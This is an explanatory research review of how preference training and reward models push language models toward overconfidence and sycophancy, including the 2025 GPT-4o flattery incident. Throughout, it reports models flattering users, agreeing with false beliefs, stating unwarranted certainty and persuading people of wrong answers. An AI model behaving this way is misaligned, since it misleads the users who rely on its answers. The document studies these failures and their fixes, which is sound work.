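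For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

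This bias would affect even a rater who cared only about accuracy. Suppose two responses each contain two errors, and the rater notices both in the cautious response but only one in the assertive response. She will choose the assertive response because she believes it is more accurate, so telling her to value accuracy more would not help.

Another group of crowdworkers rated the responses' overall quality. More assertive responses got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good responses may come across as more assertive.

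Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four sets of paired responses that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen responses and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a response with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly less common in chosen responses (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain responses slightly more often than either hedged or emphatic ones.

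These raters were therefore biased against hedges but not in favour of emphatic certainty. Training a model on their choices rewards it most for stating its answers plainly. People rely on plain statements about as much as on emphatic ones, so the model can sound sure just by leaving out hedges. A developer who looked only for boastful language would miss the problem.

The bias in these data was small, and hedges may not have caused it. A response that hedges may also be vaguer or less accurate, and raters could have rejected it for that reason. Both studies used models and data from 2023 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how the problem could have started than of how large it is now.

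### How strongly do reward models penalise hedges?

Reward models usually convert the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater would choose the first response:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, the predicted chance that raters will prefer either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Zhou and colleagues took a reward model trained on the four data sets and used it to score short responses to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The 5.89-point lead of plain statements over hedged ones implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, although raters had shown only a slight bias against hedges.

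The bias may look stronger here because these responses differed in little except their wording. Raters usually compare responses that also differ in content and length, so a hedge decides only a few of their choices. When two responses differ only in a hedge, even a small penalty for hedging will make a reward model prefer the plain response every time. But a small penalty doesn't explain why the plain response scores so much higher.

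In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor responses that state high numerical confidence. They made two copies of the same response and added a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one, and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair. They also became worse at picking the better response in a pair when it carried a low confidence score and the worse response carried a high one.

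This experiment compared high confidence with low confidence, but compared neither with a copy that had no confidence score, so it doesn't show whether the reward models favoured high confidence or penalised low confidence. The results for plain statements suggest that the penalty may matter more.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a more current test on five reward models, including the one then at the top of a widely used leaderboard. They argued that a reward model capable of doing a task should rank answers in this order:

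right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

Hedging improves a wrong answer by warning the user, though it makes a right answer slightly less useful. Fein and colleagues hedged answers by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before them. They used four collections of questions, including school mathematics and MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. The table shows how often each reward model favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer on MMLU, and how many percentage points of accuracy it lost across the four collections when the right answer was hedged. The figures after the slash show the effect of a correction described below.

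| Reward model | Favours hedged wrong answer over direct wrong answer, before / after correction | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, before / after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 38% / 49% | 9.4 / −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% / 83% | 30.6 / −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% / 70% | 23.1 / 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% / 80% | 22.6 / 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% / 47% | 27.1 / 0.8 |

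All five reward models favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones overall. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it favoured the hedged version 63% of the time. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one 54% of the time.

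DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models and the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost the least accuracy. It had little to lose because it did no better than chance on ordinary mathematics answers, so its smaller loss isn't evidence that newer models have become more biased.

A reward model might reasonably favour a direct answer if it mistakes that answer for a right one. To check this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions by whether each model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. Its penalty for hedging therefore hardly depended on whether it could identify the right answer.

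### Removing the penalty

Before it computes a score, a reward model represents a response as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the direction in which hedging tends to shift the list. They then removed that direction from each new response:

corrected list = h − (p · h)p

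Here *h* is the original list of numbers, *p* is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and *p · h* measures how far *h* extends in that direction. If the list had only two numbers and hedging changed only the first, the correction would set the first to zero and leave the second alone.

The correction removed nearly all of the accuracy loss. It also made Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers on MMLU depend more on whether the model could identify the right answer. After the correction, the model favoured the direct version of the right answer 65% of the time when it could identify that answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't. The correction for hedging left the reward models' average accuracy on a broad test of response quality at 70.1%.

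The correction worked less reliably for stated confidence. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether the model was right. A full correction roughly doubled this correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.18 to 0.39, but reduced it for Skywork-Llama-8B, from 0.35 to 0.13. For some models, the correction apparently removed useful information along with the bias.

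The method failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce the reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion without also reducing the reward for agreeing with a right one, or causing other problems. This makes sense because a hedge has a recognisable form, while agreement looks much the same whether the user is right or wrong.

### Do trained models become overconfident?

Fein and colleagues didn't test whether language models learn these biases from reward models. Earlier evidence came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which showed that the model's token probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before post-training, the stage that includes preference training, and less closely afterwards.

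Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also found that preference training made answer probabilities look miscalibrated. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a single adjustment, called temperature scaling, largely fixed this. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same rule. At a temperature of 2, for example, it takes the square root of the odds between two answers, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and 90% becomes 75%. Since one rule largely fixed the miscalibration, preference training seems to have exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them.

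Users usually see a model's words instead of its probabilities. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families to express their certainty, the versions without preference training used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the preference-trained versions did the reverse. This could happen even if raters don't reward emphasis, because many of the prompts asked for one kind of phrase or the other, and the reward model had penalised hedges more heavily than emphatic phrases.

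Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a lot of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses were of similar quality. They called this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training. They asked four publicly available models common-sense questions and told them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the training, the ratings were spread over the scale, but afterwards they were mostly near the top.

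Higher confidence is overconfidence only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. Leng and colleagues also ran preference training themselves and report that it made calibration worse, but their detailed results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, expected calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, another small model, it rose in most comparisons, but only slightly.

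On mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B became better calibrated even though its confidence rose slightly. When the model reasoned step by step, preference training raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the model's average confidence was about 99% before preference training and nearly 100% after it. Preference training couldn't have created this overconfidence, because the model was already almost certain of its answers.

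In a more recent experiment, training did not increase overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 600 steps using Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that heavily penalised hedges. On trivia questions, the model's average stated confidence was 81% before training and 80% after it, while its accuracy stayed at 56%. Its calibration error barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.25.

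A biased reward model therefore doesn't always make a language model's stated confidence worse. But the experiment used one small model that its developer had already instruction-tuned, so the model may have become overconfident before the experiment. The researchers also measured only the percentage the model gave when asked for its confidence, so they might have missed it if the model had stopped using phrases such as "I'm not sure" in ordinary responses.

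Preference training can also mislead people without making a model express more confidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers under time limits. After preference training, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people that its answers were right, and they approved more of its wrong answers. A model can do this by making a better case for a wrong answer, which a calibration test based on stated percentages might not detect.

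### Could other kinds of training explain overconfidence?

Models can also learn to guess confidently without any human approval. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Developers who choose models by their scores on such tests will favour those that always guess.

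A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining earns zero. If the model is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, on average. The model should then guess only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning where a program checks the model's solution to a mathematics problem or runs its code. If the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for anything else, the model gets the most reward by always attempting an answer. The reward is also the same whether the model states 50% or 100% confidence, so it doesn't train the model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy.

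Rewards based only on the final answer help explain why models guess, but they are a weaker explanation for why models don't hedge. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to "42" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's 42". Raters and reward models score these answers differently, so preference training is the more likely reason for a missing hedge. But developers use several kinds of training on the same model, so the behaviour of a finished chatbot can't show how much each contributed.

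Some reward models favour long responses, so developers may add a penalty for length, but this can also make language models overconfident. When Lamparth and colleagues repeated their experiment with a strong length penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. On trivia questions, stated confidence was 84% with the penalty and 80% without it, while accuracy was 41% with the penalty and 56% without it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall.

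The gap between confidence and accuracy on the trivia questions was therefore 43 percentage points with the penalty and 24 without it. Of the 19 extra points, 15 came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedges, which reward models already penalise, but they did not test this explanation directly.

### What happens when developers change the reward?

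Changing only the reward in the training process gives better evidence about cause. Leng and colleagues did this by retraining a reward model on responses with confidence scores attached. The model learned to give responses people had chosen a higher score when the stated confidence was high, and responses people had rejected a higher score when it was low.

They then trained two versions of the language models on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One version used the retrained reward model, and the other used the original for comparison. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. CommonsenseQA tests common sense, SciQ tests science, and TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions.

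| Training | CommonsenseQA, accuracy / calibration error | SciQ, accuracy / calibration error | TruthfulQA, accuracy / calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72% / 0.21 | 87% / 0.09 | 41% / 0.46 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76% / 0.17 | 91% / 0.07 | 47% / 0.43 |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, original reward model | 77% / 0.22 | 90% / 0.10 | 44% / 0.55 |
| Same prompts, retrained reward model | 77% / 0.12 | 90% / 0.03 | 47% / 0.40 |
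| Same prompts, adjusted reward | 77% / 0.05 | 91% / 0.03 | 45% / 0.35 |

With the original reward model, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 99% or more on all three sets, which suggests that the language model had learned to claim near certainty on almost every question. On two other sets, arithmetic problems and counting objects, its confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, meaning it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The retrained reward model reduced calibration error on all three sets in the table without making the language model less accurate. Because the two versions differed only in the reward model, this is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence. The difference between the original reward model and ordinary preference training was smaller and less consistent for Mistral 7B.

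This may also explain why Lamparth and colleagues found no change. They trained their model on ordinary requests, which rarely call for a percentage, so the reward model had few stated percentages to score. Leng and colleagues asked their model to state its confidence during training, so the reward model could reward the highest figure directly.

The last row of the table shows a different method, which leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

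adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, *m* is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 100% confidence adds a point and stating 0% subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, the effects reverse.

This adjustment discourages confidence in bad answers, but the model can still gain by overstating its confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring one point above average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below. The adjustment then averages 0.8(*s* − 0.5), or 0.16 points if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. The model does best by claiming certainty whenever it expects an above-average score. The score also reflects what people are likely to prefer, which may not be the truth.

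Neither method clearly made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, the AUROC of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence was 0.65 after ordinary preference training, 0.61 with the retrained reward model and 0.59 with the adjusted reward. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it was no more useful to users deciding which answers to doubt.

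### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to someone who states the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one example. Developers can combine it with a reward for being right:

reward = *c* − (*c* − *q*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

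*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

As the model's stated confidence *q* increases, its average reward changes at a rate of 2(*p* − *q*), where *p* is its probability of being right. The model therefore gains by raising *q* when it is below *p* and lowering it when it is above *p*, so the average reward is highest when the two are equal. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70% confidence, but about 0.43 if it states 95%.

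The rule also rewards accuracy. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward simplifies to *p*², so the model does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The rule needs the extra reward for correct answers because, under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The rule also rewards discrimination, which helps a user decide which answers to check. A model that matched the third advisor in the opening section, who said "90%" on half of the questions and "50%" on the rest, would score 0.53 on average instead of 0.49.

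In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) compared a reward of this form with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. The ordinary method made calibration worse. The combined reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used in training. Both methods rewarded correct answers, so the difference suggests that training on checkable answers need not produce overconfidence if the reward also scores stated confidence.

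This reward controls the percentage a model states, but not necessarily its tone. A model could learn to give an accurate confidence figure, such as 60%, when asked for one and still answer other questions without hedging. The reward also requires a correct answer to compare with the model's. Developers have one for most mathematics problems, but usually not for advice about changing jobs or settling a quarrel, where they still rely largely on what people prefer.

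## Does training on human preferences make language models agree with users?

People tend to like chatbots that take their side. If raters do too, preference training could teach language models to agree with users as well as to sound sure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first detailed evidence, from tests of five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. One assistant correctly named John Donne as the author of a poem, but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user said it was hers.

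Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback and partly in other ways. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the human preference comparisons to find out whether the feedback contributed to the assistants' agreement with users.

### What did raters reward?

They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 judged which response in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy or agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

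probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …))

Here *d* is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if it has less, and 0 if the two are equal, and *w* is how much raters cared about that feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters chose, though raters also favored truthful responses. No feature changed the probability that raters chose a response by more than about six percentage points, so they would choose a response that matched the user's beliefs over an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time.

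This analysis doesn't separate agreement with false beliefs from agreement with true ones, which is usually just a correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in three sets of comparisons. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response supported it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more supportive response than the less supportive one.

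| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's set, the chosen response was more supportive than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs, less supportive in 24.9%, and equally supportive in the rest. When the two differed in supportiveness, raters therefore chose the more supportive one about 59% of the time. This is close to Sharma and colleagues' estimate, although theirs held other features constant.

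Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' responses and where voters strongly favoured responses that supported invalid claims about morals or relationships. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values, slightly favoured responses that didn't support such claims. So the preference for agreement seems to depend on who rates the responses and what they are asked to judge.

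Even if raters reward agreement only when it is warranted, a model trained on their preferences could learn to agree with users who are wrong. If most users in the data are right, the more supportive response will usually be the better one, and a reward model may learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the comparisons to test it.

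### When agreement competes with a correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They then compared the reward model's scores for a response that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake.

When the correction gave no explanation, the agreeing response scored higher for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose the agreeing responses from thousands of attempts for their persuasiveness, while the corrections were brief. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response. But for the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

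Human raters also usually preferred an explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging responses to someone else's misconceptions, so they had no reason to feel flattered, and they could not look anything up. Some probably chose the agreeing response because it convinced them, just as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors in assertive text. Raters can therefore reward sycophancy even when they are trying to reward the truth.

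Sharma and colleagues tested how such a reward model would affect a chatbot by using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 responses to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the reward model's picks were still sycophantic. A scorer that always favoured the truth would have picked sycophantic responses about 25% of the time, presumably because all 4,096 were sycophantic in those cases. If so, when a truthful response was available, the reward model picked a sycophantic one about two thirds of the time.

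However, selecting responses with this reward model sometimes made them less sycophantic. When a model wrote up to 32 responses without instructions to be sycophantic, picking the highest-scoring one reduced both agreement with wrong suggestions and repetition of users' mistakes about poems. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model repeated users' mistakes about poems more often and gave more biased feedback. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

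### How training amplifies a small advantage

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of when preference training increases agreement. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.) They start with the ideal result of training a model to earn a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour:

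new probability of a response = old probability × e^(β*r*) ÷ *Z*

Here *r* is the response's reward, β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore changes how often the model gives each response, but it cannot produce one that the original model would never have given.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the model either agrees or corrects it, and every agreeing response earns one point more than every correcting response. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, or about 2.72. A model that originally agreed 20% of the time will now agree 0.2 × 2.72 ÷ (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or about 40% of the time, while one that originally agreed 1% of the time will agree only about 2.7% of the time.

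| Agreement before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |

Training therefore has less effect when the model almost never gives the agreeing response, because there is little to amplify. Stronger training can partly overcome this limit, as the last column shows. The model must also reliably give the correct answer after a user suggests a wrong one. If it answers a neutral question correctly 99% of the time but agrees with 20% of users who suggest the wrong answer, the first row applies.

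In practice, responses of the same kind earn different rewards. Let *p* be the original rate of agreement, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the averages of e^(β*r*) among agreeing and correcting responses. Then

new rate of agreement = *pm*₁ ÷ (*pm*₁ + (1 − *p*)*m*₀)

Agreement increases whenever *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. When β is small, which of the two is greater nearly always depends on which kind of response earns the higher average reward. When β is larger, a few responses with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

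### How raters' bias enters the reward

If a reward model fits raters' choices perfectly, the difference between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose the first response over the second. The agreeing response's one-point advantage in the example therefore means raters choose it about 73% of the time.

A much smaller bias can still have a large effect. If raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the reward advantage is only 0.41. With β at 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 27% of the time. But each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so with β at 5 the model will agree 65% of the time.

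Average rewards can also mislead developers about whether training will increase agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. The absurd responses score so badly that agreeing responses have a slightly lower average reward than corrections. But with β at 1, training still raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 25%, because it makes the plausible responses more common. It also nearly eliminates the absurd ones, which makes the remaining sycophancy harder to spot.

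Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may think it kinder to support the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and choose the response that agrees with them. The second reason should matter most when people rate responses to their own messages, since they are especially likely to hold the beliefs expressed there. Shapira and colleagues therefore predict that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters, but they have not tested this.

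### How often does agreement earn more?

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such rewards are, using factual questions in which a user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. Three public reward models then scored the responses.

Responses that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, corrections received as much or more, so the rewards favoured the truth more often than not. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

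Part of the difference may be due to style. Shapira and colleagues obtained the two kinds of response by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive responses may have sounded more encouraging or hedged less, and reward models give lower scores to hedged responses. The researchers acknowledge this problem and did not control for length or tone.

They next tested whether these scores predicted sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. As N increased, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher. This could help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the same reward model can increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after preference training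 than before it.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = ln(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀) ÷ β

If *m*₁ is no greater than *m*₀, no penalty is needed. In the example where agreement earns one point more, the penalty is one point. The model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training will still agree with 20% afterwards, so the penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove existing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the result of ordinary training less than any other way of preventing the increase.

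The penalty requires a program that can detect both when the model agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. If the program can detect only agreement, it will also subtract one point for agreeing with true beliefs. A model that would otherwise agree with 80% of true beliefs would then agree with only 60%. Fein and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to correct reward models directly.

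Detecting agreement is hard too, since a response can support a user's view just by choosing which facts to mention. During training, a model may find ways of agreeing that the detector misses. Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single penalty for all false beliefs. This would be too harsh on some prompts and too lenient on others. They did not train a model with their penalty, so they could not measure how much it would reduce the other benefits of preference training. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

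### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

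ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that an update to ChatGPT had added a reward based on these ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

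Adding users' ratings to the reward can change which response training favors, depending on how much weight the ratings get. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing response, while users' ratings score the agreeing response two points higher. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction wins by 0.4 points, but if they make up 50%, the agreeing response wins by 0.5 points.

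Thumbs-up ratings are also the kind that Shapira and colleagues expect to be most biased, because they come from the person whose belief or decision is under discussion. Someone who has just described a quarrel with her sister may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side before she knows whether the advice was good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

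OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the case, reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem and that testers were told to focus on tone and style, without specific instructions to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and the users' positive reactions persuaded the company to release the update.

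The A/B tests were a poor check for flattery because they measured users' approval, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' immediate approval. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the tests. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but it was harder to quantify.

OpenAI restored an earlier version of the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to steer models away from sycophancy by changing its training methods and system prompts (the instructions a model receives before each conversation), and to add more safeguards for honesty. These were plans, so they aren't evidence that the changes worked.

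The case shows that a company can release a very sycophantic model after adding users' ratings to its training, but not how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused. OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake is plausible and fits the mathematics, but outsiders cannot test it by repeating the training without the ratings.

### Can developers avoid the problem by replacing human raters?

Developers can use another language model as the judge, but it may also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guidelines for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, but in the guidelines for social harmony, Claude instructed the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

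The researchers used such guidelines to train Llama 3.2 3B. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and for each one they trained one version of the model to promote the value and another to promote its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the versions that promoted the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those that promoted the opposites and 37.9% for a version trained with neutral guidelines. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values. When the researchers picked 20 values at random instead, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

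Another option is to reward a model without asking anyone which answer is better. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer the same true-or-false question several times and predict, each time, how often its other attempts would say "true". An answer earned more if it was more common than the model had predicted, and accurate predictions earned a separate reward. For example, if 60% of attempts say "true" when the predictions averaged 50%, "true" earns ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.18, and "false" earns about −0.22. An answer gets no extra reward for being common if it is common only because the model expects, on every attempt, that its other attempts will side with the user.

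After this training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training worked about as well as two methods that use correct answers, but took considerably more computing power. Its reward is not based on whether an answer is true, so it can help a model report what it has already learned but cannot correct a mistake that all the model's attempts share.

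A model can also become more agreeable without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points, with changes ranging from almost none for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Chatbots that store information about their users may therefore agree with them more than they do in tests that leave this information out.

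### Does rewarding agreement also harm calibration?

A sycophantic model is not necessarily overconfident. If users are right 60% of the time, a model that repeats their answers with a stated confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, though it gives them no new information. If its stated confidence is 95%, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. Training that rewards agreement could produce either kind of model.

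Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. During training, the model earned one point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost one for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn up to half a point for using confident words. For comparison, Sahoo trained another copy on correct answers to trivia questions. All the versions then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and Sahoo measured each version's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer.

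| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 0.097 |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with planted errors | 54.9% | 0.103 |

Calibration error rose by only 0.006 compared with the original model, and the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38). If the training had no effect, chance would produce a change at least this large about 38% of the time. The difference from the model trained on trivia was also not significant (*p* = 0.41). Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not find a collapse in calibration. Sahoo uses the phrase to describe where the trend might lead.

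Sahoo also adjusted each version's probabilities using 200 of the questions and measured the error on the other 800. The sycophantic version's error fell to 0.042, slightly above the 0.037 of the version trained on trivia. Sahoo interprets this difference as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. But the original model, which had received no such reward, had an error of 0.060 after the same adjustment.

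The result doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless either. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected two of the three planted errors that Sahoo sampled, and 750 steps of training may not have made it much more sycophantic. Sahoo suggests that longer training might have a larger effect. The training also rewarded confident wording, while the test measured probabilities, so the model could have started to sound surer without any change in its measured calibration.

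The test questions also contained no opinions from users. A model could be well calibrated on such questions but become badly overconfident when it agrees with a user who is wrong. To test this more directly, researchers could ask the same questions with a right suggestion from the user, a wrong suggestion and no suggestion, and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy in each case.

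## When a user objects, do trained models hold firm or give way?

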